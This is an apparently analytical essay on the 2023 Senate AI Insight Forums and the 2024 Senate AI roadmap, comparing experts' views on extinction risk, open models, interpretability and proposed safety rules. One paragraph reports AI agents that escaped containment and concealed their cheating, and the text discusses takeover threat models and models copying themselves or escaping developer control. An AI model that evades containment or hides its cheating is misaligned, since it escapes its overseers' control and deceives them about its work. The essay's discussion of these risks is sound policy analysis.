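Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, argued that Congress should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a car or an armed drone. Horsepower is a poor guide to how dangerous a motor is, so he thought it made no sense to judge a model by the computation used to train it, as President Biden's order did. He wanted rules to depend on the application and how many people it reaches. A chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter duties than a research project with 100 users.

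Reach is a sensible measure for disinformation, but one user may be enough to start a pandemic. The motor comparison also holds only if a model does nothing until somebody builds it into a product. Bengio and Russell worried about systems that could act on their own, possibly from inside the developer's computers.

Ng had talked to many of the people who feared extinction and still saw no plausible way for AI to cause it. To show how he would measure the risk, he split one scenario into three steps and estimated the chance of each over the next 100 years.

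| Step | Ng's estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 0.1% | Advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm |
| Other leading systems neither raise the alarm nor stop it | Less than 1% | Companies, universities and society are getting better at identifying AI risks |
| The system gains the means to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons | Less than 1% | Safeguards make such weapons very hard to reach |

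Multiplying the three figures gives one in ten million. Ng offered the calculation as an illustration and admitted that his assumptions were debatable, but he believed the real risk was "vanishingly small".

The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have already gone wrong. A system capable enough to threaten humanity would probably also be good at hiding and at manipulating people, which would make the last two steps much more likely. With estimates of 10%, 30% and 30%, the same method gives 0.9%, or 90,000 times the original result. The calculation also leaves out other routes, such as the gradual handover of decisions that Bengio described, in which no AI system has to choose a murderous goal.

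Later events have weakened Ng's reason for his lowest figure. The AI agents that Bengio described to the UN Security Council in 2026 had escaped containment and concealed their cheating. A system may therefore be able to state what people want and still do something else. But nothing suggests that those agents had the goal of hurting anyone. Ng's method is still useful because two people who fill in the table can see which step they disagree about.

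Ng also thought that the fear of extinction was harmful. Some students were avoiding AI because they did not want to contribute to extinction, and leaders in Washington had less time for products that were already risky. On biological weapons, he pointed out that ChatGPT can explain how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still hard. He also expected an early warning, because rich drug companies would learn to make many cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist group could make a weapon.

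He did ask Congress for more money so that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy could hire AI engineers to list realistic scenarios and estimate the odds of each. He also wanted researchers and journalists to have access to information from the largest platforms, a request similar to one Surya Mattu had made a month earlier.

### Casado on "doomerism" and open models

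Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further than Ng. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he put "AI Doomerism" first in his list of the greatest technological risks. He complained that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data, and he feared that they would provoke rules that stifled innovation and would draw attention away from cyberattacks and the protection of consumers' data.

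Most of his statement defended open models. He argued that limiting them would leave a few large corporations in charge of AI and shut out academics who cannot afford to train large models themselves. He also warned that overbearing rules would help China militarily and increase its influence over the technology other countries use. He did not address the obvious objection that the Chinese army can also download American open models.

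Casado's argument about security relied on an analogy with ordinary open-source software, where thousands of programmers can read the code and find its faults. Nobody can check a language model that way, because its parameters are billions of numbers with no labels. He acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often called models black boxes, but wrote that recent advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem", which would make his analogy much stronger if it were true.

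### Had anyone solved the black-box problem?

Three other guests contradicted Casado in writing the same day. Russell wrote that researchers can examine the internals of these models but find them "largely impossible to understand". Kaplan hoped researchers would one day be able to audit a model as programmers review code, but called this "a very difficult problem". Bourgon wrote that people did not really understand how the systems work.

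Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that his claim was untrue, according to the If Anyone Builds It web page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* The page accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Bourgon's organisation, so its publishers have a side in this dispute. The page also reports that Andreessen Horowitz made almost the same claim to President Biden and to the British Parliament. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Signatories of the firm's text included Tyler Cowen, the economist whose views at the second forum are unknown, and the programmer John Carmack, who said he had not proofread it.

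Researchers have made some progress since. By the end of 2024, a laboratory called Transluce had investigated why chatbots answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Its researchers found that the parts of a small Llama model that were most active when it answered included some associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. Outsiders could do this work only because Meta had published the model's parameters, which supports one of Casado's other points.

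Explaining one mistake in a small model is very far from understanding a large one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers what the field had yet to solve. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote it, as did Max Tegmark from the second forum. The same year, university researchers told the government in Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI* that AI systems are currently black boxes. *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), by the investor SignalFire, quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

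Nanda's position is more moderate than Amodei's sentence suggests. He told Wiblin that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". The interview includes a comparison to biology, in which scientists can learn a great deal about an organism without ever understanding it completely. This view fits the Transluce result well, but it does not support Casado's claim to the Senate that the problem was over.

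### Omaar and Bourgon on a risk nobody has seen

Hodan Omaar worked for ITIF, the think tank whose president had disagreed with Daron Acemoglu about automation. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she compared the fear of AGI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Some physicists had written papers about such dangers and the media had made the fear worse, but no dangerous black hole appeared. She also objected to the phrase "God-like AI" because it implied that scientists were arrogantly meddling with nature.

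The collider is a weaker precedent than it looks, because physicists had evidence to answer the fear. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with even more energy for billions of years. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines more capable than people. Omaar still thought senators should find out more about the risk, since they could not know which experts were right.

She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would try to agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to notify if a system passed. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. She thought this more promising than a scientific panel like the one on climate change, because research on AI safety was so new that a consensus might not mean much. A common definition would have helped the senators, because their guests used the term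 in different ways. But tests that detect AGI only after somebody has built it may give warning too late.

Bourgon wrote that if developers built AI smarter than humans before anyone had solved alignment, human extinction was the most likely outcome. Russell had called the risk unacceptable and Bengio had called catastrophe a distinct possibility, but neither had called it the most likely outcome. Bourgon thought alignment was solvable in principle but might take several generations of research.

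Much of Bourgon's reasoning was similar to theirs. Developers grow models more than they design them, so they don't know what goals a model has. Once AI can do a task such as chess, it usually overtakes people quickly. People have wiped out other species without hating them, because those species were in the way of human goals. These points explain how a disaster could happen, but not why it would be the most likely outcome. For that, Bourgon relied on MIRI's judgement, after more than a decade of research, that humanity was nowhere near a solution. Kaplan, who worked on the same problem, thought making AI safe might turn out to be easy.

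Bourgon's proposals were also stronger than the professors':

- A new federal office would license the development of frontier models. Until it existed, companies would report tests for dangerous abilities to the government's new AI Safety Institute, which could stop a project that threatened national security.
- A registry would record where advanced AI chips are, who owns them and what they are for.
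- An international coalition would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips from other countries.
- The United States would also explore an alliance that confined such chips to a few large, monitored data centres, with no exceptions for armies.

Bourgon admitted that this would probably take unprecedented cooperation between countries. He also commented on Anthropic's policy by name. He thought companies had an almost irresistible financial incentive to keep going even if their models became dangerous, so the government had to require safeguards.

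### Two hours and a thirty-second question

Schumer planned an hour on risks, led by him and Senator Young, and an hour on solutions, led by Senators Rounds and Heinrich. He said in his opening statement that he did not want to cause panic. His questions included how many breakthroughs remained before superintelligent AI, how AI systems would affect each other as people supervised them less, and whether other countries would slow down if the United States did. He also asked for new metaphors, because he had heard enough about fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. In their written statements, Ng had used metaphors of electricity, Russell of nuclear power and Bengio of uranium.

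Then he gave each of the 17 guests thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for AGI. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to advanced AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that the answers were "all over the place" and that some people declined to answer. One guest found it "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up but would not give his own figure.

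Casado remembered it slightly differently, saying in a public conversation with Young the following March that Young had asked him the question (Casado, 2024, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*). Both accounts may be right, since the two senators led the same hour. Casado asked Young for his own p(doom), and Young answered, "low, but not non-existent".

Three guests described their replies to Miller. Bourgon gave a figure "somewhere in the double digits", but said that the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) would all be unacceptably high. Omaar gave no number and said that her estimate was about the same as for other unproven risks, such as the black hole. Russell rejected the question. He said that doom "is not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are deciding what will happen, not predicting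 the weather.

Russell had a good point. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 20% if companies carry on as they are and 2% under strict rules. Their p(doom) depends on how likely they think Congress is to impose those rules, so a senator who hears "5%" learns little about the danger or the rules. Bourgon's answers illustrate this. If he thought there was a 40% chance that developers would build such AI too early, and a 60% chance of extinction if they did, his overall figure would be 24%. Extinction could then be the most likely result of building it too early and still be unlikely overall.

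Even so, a decision requires some idea of the odds. With eight billion people alive, Ng's one in ten million means an average of 800 deaths over a century, and few people would want to license an industry because of that. Odds of one in six mean more than a billion. Russell could have given the senators two estimates, one for each choice they might make, to show them how much he thought regulation could achieve.

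Okezue Bell of Fidutam told Miller that guests argued less about whether AGI was possible than about whether it should be the main doomsday scenario. The Washington Examiner reported a clear divide over how great the danger was. Casado later told Young that he thought the concerns raised at the forum were about all computers, or the internet, and not AI. Some guests wished they had spent more time on solutions.

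The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who were not in the room, also objected to the question. They discussed Congress on their podcast two weeks later, and in *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (2023) they criticised an "alarmist fixation" on p(doom) when data privacy laws were overdue.

The question would probably seem less surreal today. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, introduced millions of people to such estimates in September 2026. Fortune (2026) took the reactions of Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as a sign that extinction had become an acceptable subject in politics.

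### Did money explain the answers?

Russell told Miller that a number of guests had said their p(doom) was zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest in AI companies, as employees or investors. He found it "a bit disappointing how much people's interests dictate their beliefs", and was surprised that senators had invited people with a reason to deny extreme risk.

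Nobody can check the pattern directly without a transcript or a published list of answers. Schumer told Axios that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, which fits Russell's account, but he did not say who they were. The written statements are the best substitute, though people may answer differently when they have only thirty seconds.

Six guests clearly fit Russell's description: Kaplan, Mądry, Ng, Casado, Robert Playter of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and Vijay Balasubramaniyan of the security company Pindrop. If three of the 17 guests had said zero for reasons unrelated to money, there would be about a 3% chance that all three were among those six. So if Russell remembered correctly, the pattern was probably not a coincidence.

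Not everyone with a financial stake dismissed the danger. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had to prepare for "less optimistic scenarios", and Mądry called work on catastrophic risk more important than ever. Both worked for companies that would lose money if Congress stopped them from training larger models. Neither man's spoken answer is known, but an answer of zero would have been hard to reconcile with what he wrote. Omaar worked for a think tank, not an AI company or an investor, yet she equated the risk with that of the collider creating a black hole.

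People's beliefs may also shape their financial interests, since someone who thinks AI is safe is more likely to invest in it, and someone who expects it to kill everyone is more likely to join MIRI. The answers would then match people's interests even if everyone was sincere. Mądry's case is a little more suggestive, because he spoke for two different employers within a year and asked for less government action when he spoke for the second. But this is only one case, and the two events had different subjects.

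Like Russell, Ng accused the other side of self-interest. He accepted that some warnings were sincere, but thought that large companies exaggerated the danger to get rules that would keep out competitors, non-profits to raise funds, and individuals for attention and speaking fees. Bourgon depended on an organisation that exists to study the danger. Rocco Casagrande's firm tested chatbots for Anthropic, so it could expect more work if governments required such tests. Ng had an interest too, because his investment firm could gain if new AI companies faced few rules.

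The university researchers had such interests too. Russell wanted a rule that would push companies to pay for research on provably safe AI, which he had studied for a decade. Bengio asked governments to fund laboratories and later founded one that received public money. Titus, who developed tests for biological AI, recommended more testing. None of them was selling an AI model, and a researcher's grant is usually tiny compared with an executive's shares, but prestige and funding can also influence people.

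Bengio's record gives the least reason to suspect self-interest, because he was warning about the field that had made him famous. He told the senators he would like someone to convince him there was nothing to worry about, and that he had collected the arguments against his view on his blog, with his replies.

Russell had a better argument than the one about money. He said people were entitled to be sceptical of the risk if they already knew how to control such AI, but nobody at the forum said they did. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to surpass people soon. It is less effective against sceptics who doubt that such AI will exist, or who think a disaster would require several unlikely failures in a row.

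### The quarrel over regulatory capture

Omaar told Miller that guests also discussed whether warnings of doom came from real fear or from motives such as regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Other guests told Miller that attendees quickly rejected the idea that regulatory capture was the motive, but Miller does not say who responded to it or how.

The suspicion stemmed from a request by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2023, he had asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences, as Fox News reported. Casado warned that calls for licensing would lead to rules that the largest companies would exploit against start-ups.

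At the eighth forum, however, OpenAI and Anthropic did not ask in writing for licences. Bourgon did, and Bengio wanted developers to need authorisation. Neither man had a product to protect, and their rules would also have applied first to the companies with the largest models. Altman's later position is another problem for the theory that OpenAI wanted licences in order to shut out its rivals. By May 2025 he and other executives were urging senators to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.

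A rule can still favour large companies even when nobody intends it to. If it costs $5 million to show that a model is safe, OpenAI could easily pay, but a small start-up might have to close. A compute threshold reduces this problem, because a company that cannot afford a huge training run would usually stay below it. Ng rejected such thresholds, though he supported lighter duties for small companies. The two sides might have found some agreement here, but none of the accounts mentions an attempt.

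### What Schumer thought they had agreed

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) named four points he thought everyone could accept. AI could bring enormous benefits but also immediate and long-term risks. Competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, if the leading companies became more open. The country needed guardrails to stop unscrupulous companies from starting a race to the bottom. And the federal government should help speed up research on alignment, which he called key to reducing existential risk.

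The support for alignment research was a success for Bengio and Russell, and even Casado objected to restrictions, not to research. Schumer's conclusion about open source is much more surprising, because Bengio and Russell had both warned about open models and his view was closer to Casado's and Ng's. Schumer repeated it to reporters, according to *Schumer stresses role of open-source AI development to avoid ‘doomsday’ scenarios* (Weber, 2023).

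Schumer did not mention a regulator, a licence or a duty to prove safety. "Guardrails" could include all three, but it could also mean a voluntary standard. Young was clearer about his preferences in March 2024, when he told Casado that his colleagues had generally come to favour regulation with "a light touch approach", and that the way to begin hedging against a catastrophe was to study it before taking more costly action. Bengio and Russell had asked for nearly the opposite, a requirement that developers show a system was safe before going ahead.

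The table compares what the eight guests wrote, and adds Russell's request for an agency at the July hearing.

| Guest | Is catastrophe likely enough to act on? | Who must prove what? | Should government restrict open models? | Is a new regulator needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Yes, by preparing now | A developer meets its own safety standards, which rise with the danger | No position | No request for one; company policies could be a model for rules |
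| Mądry | Yes, and companies should measure the risk | OpenAI tests its models against its own thresholds | No position | No request for one |
| Ng | Not extinction; other risks need study | Agencies and academics estimate each risk | No burdensome rules | No; fund existing agencies and regulate applications |
| Casado | No | People who predict disaster must provide data | No | No request for one; he opposes licensing |
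| Omaar | Unknown, but worth studying | An institute tests whether a system is AGI | No position | She proposes a research institute |
| Bourgon | Yes; extinction is the likeliest result of building too early | Scientists must broadly agree that it is safe to proceed | Not by name, but dangerous systems must stay out of careless hands | Yes, with a global coalition |
| Russell | Yes | Developers prove before release that a system will not cross red lines | Only copies that register themselves and can be shut down | Yes |
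| Bengio | Yes | Developers show safety before full training and before release | A regulator decides for powerful models | He wants a regulator that can stop development |

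## May 2024: what the Senate roadmap took from the researchers

The four hosts released their policy roadmap on 15 May 2024 (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). The hosts backed the research money that university researchers had asked for, but turned most of the safety rules the researchers had proposed into questions for Senate committees. They left out licences, registration and the regulator's off-switch.

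### What kind of document it is

The roadmap has 31 pages, 16 of them on policy. Its eight policy chapters match the eight forums that followed the inaugural one. The chapter on innovation is more than four pages long, and the chapter on AI risks is about one and a half. An introduction, the guest lists and a short summary of each forum make up most of the rest.

The roadmap is a nonbinding paper, not a bill, by the four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They described its contents as areas of consensus that "merit bipartisan consideration" and added that the list was not exhaustive. They addressed most of their recommendations to committees, using verbs such as "encourages", "explore" and "consider". The wording affects how much a committee would have to do. A committee could "investigate" open models by holding a single hearing, but following the advice on shared research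 computers would require the Senate to pass the CREATE AI Act.

The hosts cited six pending bills by number, all in the chapters on innovation, the workforce and high-impact uses. They cited none in the chapter on AI risks, although a legislative framework proposing licences and independent audits for models like GPT-4 was already circulating in Congress.

### How the hosts summed up the eighth forum

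In the roadmap, the hosts renamed the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and did not use the word "alignment". They mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in the introduction, but the policy chapters do not contain that phrase or the words "catastrophic" or "existential".

The Working Group summarized the forum in one paragraph, writing that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" about catastrophic risks. Participants agreed that more research was necessary, including "standard baselines for risk assessment". Several thought that dealing with short-term harms would provide "better standing and infrastructure" for dealing with long-term ones.

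This echoes Alexander Titus's request for baselines and the argument by Janet Haven, of the non-profit Data & Society, that laws against present harms would build the institutions needed later. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell's main demand, that developers should have to prove safety, is missing. There is also no mention of a regulator, although Miller listed "AI regulatory bodies" and "risk thresholds" among the topics that guests discussed. The hosts recorded almost none of the solutions, even though they had set aside the second hour for them.

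The summaries of other forums also differ slightly from earlier accounts. At the first forum, every guest raised a hand for a government role in regulating AI, but the roadmap reports that they agreed government had a role "in fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails". After the second forum, Schumer said that "almost all" of the experts wanted significant federal funding, but the roadmap reports that all of them agreed to specific amounts. These differences are a reason not to treat the summaries as minutes.

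### The proposals compared

The table below compares 19 proposals by university researchers with the closest passage in the roadmap. "Adopted" means the hosts recommended the substance of the proposal. "Weakened" means they kept a vaguer or voluntary version, or asked a committee to study the subject. "Absent" means no passage would do what the researcher wanted.

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin asked for a ban on black-box models in high-stakes decisions unless nobody could build an equally accurate model that people understand. The forums' hosts weakened this request, asking committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

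| Proposal | Researchers who made it | Closest text in the roadmap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research | Venkatasubramanian, with other guests at the second forum | Reach this level "as soon as possible" | Adopted |
| Shared research computing | Venkatasubramanian | Pass the CREATE AI Act and fund the shared computers | Adopted |
| Stricter rules for AI that the government buys | Narayanan | The government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" | Adopted |
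| Proof of safety before release | Bengio, Russell, Tegmark | Companies should test systems and hold back those below industry standards | Weakened |
| Required evaluation before deployment | Tegmark, Bengio | Committees should work out when to require it | Weakened |
| Compute threshold | Bengio | Rules should focus on capabilities, with proxy metrics meanwhile | Weakened |
| Restrictions on powerful open models | Bengio, Russell, Tegmark | Committees should investigate different ways to release models | Weakened |
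| Rules that prepare for AGI | Bengio, Russell | Committees should define AGI and assess its likelihood and risks | Weakened |
| Hardware that blocks unsafe AI | Russell | Committees should look into on-chip security mechanisms | Weakened |
| Public frontier laboratories in several democracies | Bengio | Congress should set up or join international research institutes | Weakened |
| Alignment and safety research | Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Nyarko | Committees should support research on the risks of AI capabilities | Weakened |
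| Baselines for biological risk | Titus | Committees should support standard methods of testing for risk | Weakened |
| Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions | Rudin | Committees should explore an explainability requirement | Weakened |
| A plan for work and income under AGI | Korinek | The hosts encourage "exploration" of displacement and possible solutions | Weakened |
| Liability for developers | Tegmark | Committees should consider whether the law needs new or clearer standards | Weakened |
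| Licences or authorisation | Tegmark, Bengio | None | Absent |
| Registration of advanced models or large training runs | Bengio, Tegmark | None; at most, a possible centre for sharing information on risks | Absent |
| An off-switch for the regulator | Bengio | None | Absent |
| A new federal regulator | Tegmark, and Russell in July 2023 | None | Absent |

By this count, the hosts adopted three proposals, weakened twelve and left out four. Two of the three adopted proposals involve public spending, and the third affects only companies that sell to the government. All four omitted proposals would have let officials track, refuse or shut down a company's model. A different choice of rows would change the totals, but probably not the overall pattern. Including Daron Acemoglu's tax reform, for instance, would have added another omission.

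Even the funding had different priorities from those some researchers wanted. Miller and Hendrix published a response from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had attended the second forum. He complained of huge investments in "extremely narrow technical investigations", although "participant after participant" had stressed broad sociotechnical research, which studies the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. The hosts' own list largely supports him. It includes biotechnology, advanced computing, robotics and materials science, followed by topics such as transparency, privacy and security. Jodi Forlizzi's request for research on how to design AI for particular workplaces has no obvious place on it.

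### From proof of safety to industry standards

The row on proof of safety matters most for the eighth forum, because Bengio made such proof his primary recommendation and Russell devoted most of his section on regulation to it. Bengio wrote that developers of potentially catastrophic AI "must demonstrate that their system will be safe" before they fully train or deploy it. Russell wrote that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that a system is safe before they release it.

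In the roadmap, the Working Group "encourages companies to perform detailed testing and evaluation", and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". This overlaps with what the two men wanted, since senators from both parties accepted that companies should test AI systems before release and that some systems should not be released.

The hosts changed almost everything else, turning a duty into encouragement. They left out the regulator, so the company would judge its own results, against standards that might come from its own industry. They also left out Bengio's earlier deadline, before full training, and Russell's red lines, such as the one against self-replication.

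Russell's rule and the roadmap differ most when nobody knows whether a system is safe. Suppose a company tests whether its new model can copy itself to other computers, and the results are unclear. Under Russell's rule, the company could not release the model, because it has not proved that the model won't do this. Under the roadmap, the company would look for an industry standard on self-replication. If there were none, it could release the model. It could also release a model that failed the standard, because doing so would only go against the senators' advice.

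A defender of the roadmap could say that a standard engineers know how to test is more useful than a proof nobody can supply. Besides asking companies to behave well, the hosts supported work on red teaming, commercial audits and security standards, and they asked committees to specify "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". A committee could have developed that into a law. But a law that required only evaluation would still let a developer release a model that did badly, even if it also required the developer to publish the results.

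### From Korinek's plan to an exploration

The resemblance in the row on work is less expected, because most employers at the workforce forum had said that AI would change jobs without fully replacing many of them. The Working Group nevertheless wrote of "increasingly capable general-purpose AI systems" with "the potential to displace human workers". It encouraged exploration of the long-term consequences and "an appropriate policy framework in response".

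Korinek had written about the "general-purpose nature" of the new systems and wanted policies that would still work if AI could do nearly all human jobs. The hosts did not repeat his forecasts in the roadmap, but they too treated large-scale job displacement as something Congress should prepare for.

Korinek had asked for an expert commission and for a detailed government plan within 12 months, but the roadmap proposes no commission, sets no deadline and puts no department in charge of preparations. It doesn't mention payments to people who lose their income, and the only kind of solution it names is "private sector best practices".

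The hosts' aim also differed a little from Korinek's. They wanted "ways to combat disruptive workforce displacement". Korinek thought policy should influence the direction of AI, but his recommendations were mostly about how people would live if displacement happened anyway. Retraining, which the hosts recommended separately, helps workers who can move to another job, but it does little in Korinek's faster scenarios, where AI could soon do the new job too.

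The hosts were more specific about statistics, writing that they were "encouraged by" a bill under which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would record how automation affects jobs and skills. These figures could eventually show which of Korinek's scenarios was coming true, but they would describe changes that had already happened, and Korinek wanted the payment system ready before anyone needed it.

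### Compute thresholds and proxies

The Working Group acknowledged that forum participants had proposed several ways to decide which AI systems needed rules. Some favored technical measures, such as the amount of computation or the number of parameters, and others wanted to classify systems by use. The Working Group preferred a third approach, based on what a system can do. Where tests could not yet measure capabilities directly, it said committees should "explore proxy metrics that may be used in the interim".

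The last point is similar to Bengio's argument for an adjustable compute threshold. He had called compute a "proxy for potentially dangerous AI", and the hosts gave proxies much the same role. They also wanted regular updates as research on AI capabilities advanced.

However, they did not name compute as the proxy or suggest a number. They also did not address timing. A regulator who tests capabilities needs at least a partly trained model. A compute threshold can apply before training starts, which is why it suited Bengio's plan. A committee could therefore follow the roadmap and still write a law that did not apply to a model until its developer had built it.

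### Open models and AGI

The hosts asked committees to study how closed, partly open and fully open models differ. Bengio had wanted a regulator to decide whether a developer could publish a powerful model, and Tegmark had wanted limits on publication as a condition of a licence. In the roadmap's risk chapter, the hosts take no position on restricting publication.

The national security chapter could lead to much stricter rules. In it, the Working Group asked for a way to determine when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The group suggested following the treatment of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. A developer could not lawfully publish a classified model, so this might restrict the most powerful open models more than Bengio's regulator would. But because the test would be the danger from an adversary,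 a model that might escape its own developer's control would not obviously meet it.

AGI also appears in the chapter on national security. The hosts noted that experts did not agree on what AGI was or when a system would count as AGI. They asked committees to define it with experts' help, estimate how likely it was and how great the risks would be, and then "develop an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis".

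The researchers who feared AGI may have been pleased that senators from both parties put it into a policy document at all. But the order of the steps favours those who wanted to wait, because if committees had to settle the definition and the odds first, a long argument over either could hold up the rules. Russell had argued that it was much better to prepare too early than too late. The passage is closer to the position of Hodan Omaar, a think-tank analyst who doubted the danger and had proposed an institute that would first agree on a definition.

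### Chips, laboratories and baselines

Three of the passages use words similar to a researcher's proposal but would do a different job.

Russell proposed computers that run only programs known to be safe in July 2023, and referred the senators to the idea in December as a way to stop anyone from deploying unsafe AI. In the roadmap's paragraph about export controls, the forums' hosts asked committees to examine the feasibility of "on-chip security mechanisms for high-end AI chips". A chip that reports its location would help to catch smugglers, but it would still run unsafe programs in any country where it was allowed.

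In the second, the hosts asked for legislation to "set up or participate in international AI research institutes" with like-minded allies. This could include the public frontier laboratories that Bengio had proposed, but an exchange programme for robotics researchers would satisfy it equally well. The hosts also wanted the institutes to take account of threats to intellectual property, whereas Bengio's plan depended on laboratories sharing what they learned.

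The roadmap kept more of Titus's proposal for baselines. The hosts supported "the development and standardization of risk testing and evaluation methodologies", which is roughly what he wanted. They also asked for money to assess AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens. But the policy chapters leave out the distinctive part of his proposal, the comparison with what people can do without AI.

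### What an explainability rule would miss

The roadmap left out a similar distinction from Rudin's proposal. Rudin limited the proposed ban mainly to cases where people use tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, to predict something uncertain, such as whether a released prisoner will commit a crime. For these problems, Rudin argued, a model small enough to fit on an index card can be as accurate as a complex one. Rudin's laboratory and a group of neurologists had built such a small model to predict seizures in critically ill patients. The doctor gives points for a few features of the patient's brain activity, adds them up and reads the risk from a table.

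Rudin also described a 2018 competition to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. The organisers had told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they thought no interpretable model could be accurate. Newer methods have since produced an accurate one for the same data. Rudin did not trust explanations added afterwards, because they often misrepresent what the black box does.

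An explainability requirement like the one the hosts wanted committees to explore could therefore produce the result Rudin warned against. A company could keep its black box, attach software that generates an explanation, and claim to have complied. Elsewhere the Working Group wrote more firmly that opaque systems "may be unacceptable" where the law already requires a clear understanding of how a system works. This would help someone who is denied a bank loan, since lenders already have to give reasons, but not people affected by decisions that no law yet requires anyone to explain. Rudin wanted the rule to cover many decisions in health care and criminal justice whether or not such a law existed.

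### Licences, registration and the off-switch

The roadmap does not call for developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, for a register of advanced models, or for an official with the power to shut a model down. The hosts suggested exploring a centre where AI companies and the government could share information about risks, but they did not propose requiring companies to report to it.

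The hosts wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, to have money for better computers and enough staff. This comes a little closer to registration. Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had asked for more money for export control enforcement to reduce chip smuggling. The funding could help officials learn which chips were leaving the country, but not who was training which models inside it.

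Elsewhere in the roadmap, the hosts asked committees to consider a ban on AI for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour, and to review whether other uses should be "either extremely limited or banned". They also wanted a framework for deciding when, or if, to put export controls on powerful AI systems. These passages allow for strict rules on particular uses and on foreign access, but they do not cover a company's decision to build a more capable model in the United States. In that respect the roadmap is closer to Andrew Ng's view, that Congress should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology, than to Bengio's.

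Some hosts may have found the missing proposals convincing. The roadmap contains what the hosts, two from each party, were prepared to recommend together, and one firm objection may have been enough to keep a proposal out. Schumer's remarks in December suggest that the need for agreement removed or softened ideas he liked. At the end of the eighth forum, he backed federal help for alignment research as a way to reduce existential risk, but the roadmap's recommendations five months later mentioned neither alignment nor existential risk.

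### What a match can prove

A resemblance between a recommendation and a professor's proposal is stronger evidence that the professor persuaded the senators if they were unlikely to have made the recommendation otherwise.

Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that a professor influenced the roadmap. If a passage had a 95% chance of appearing without the professor's influence and would certainly appear with it, finding it raises the probability of influence only to 51%. If the passage had a 20% chance of appearing without that influence and an 80% chance with it, finding it would raise the probability to 80%. These invented numbers illustrate why an unusual proposal is better evidence of influence than a popular one.

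A federal commission had recommended the $32 billion a year in 2021, and investors, executives and professors all supported it at the second forum. The proposal for shared research computing is older. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) recounts that the same commission proposed a national AI research infrastructure in March 2020. The researchers may have made these requests easier to support, but the hosts did not need them to come up with either idea.

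Testing had almost as many supporters. *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Trask, 2023) said that leading AI companies, the Biden administration, foreign policymakers and members of the Senate already agreed that outsiders needed to verify the safety of AI systems. Trask led OpenMined and spoke at the seventh forum, a week before Bengio and Russell. The focus on capabilities could also have come from companies. Mądry had told the senators that OpenAI was investing in "rigorous capability evaluations", and Anthropic's safety policy became stricter as models became more dangerous.

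The senators also had their own agenda. Schumer opened the eighth forum by announcing that the guests would discuss AGI and the pros and cons of open models. The hosts had already included bug bounty programmes, which they recommended in the roadmap's chapter on risks, in a bill they introduced in 2023. President Biden's executive order had used a compute threshold five weeks before Bengio endorsed one.

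Similar wording can also be misleading. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic was concerned about AI's effects "in the short, medium, and long term", and the hosts asked for rules that consider "short-, medium-, and long-term risks". Both this phrase and the word "baselines" are probably ordinary expressions that several people would use. If "baselines" proved that Titus influenced the roadmap, this phrase should also prove that Anthropic did.

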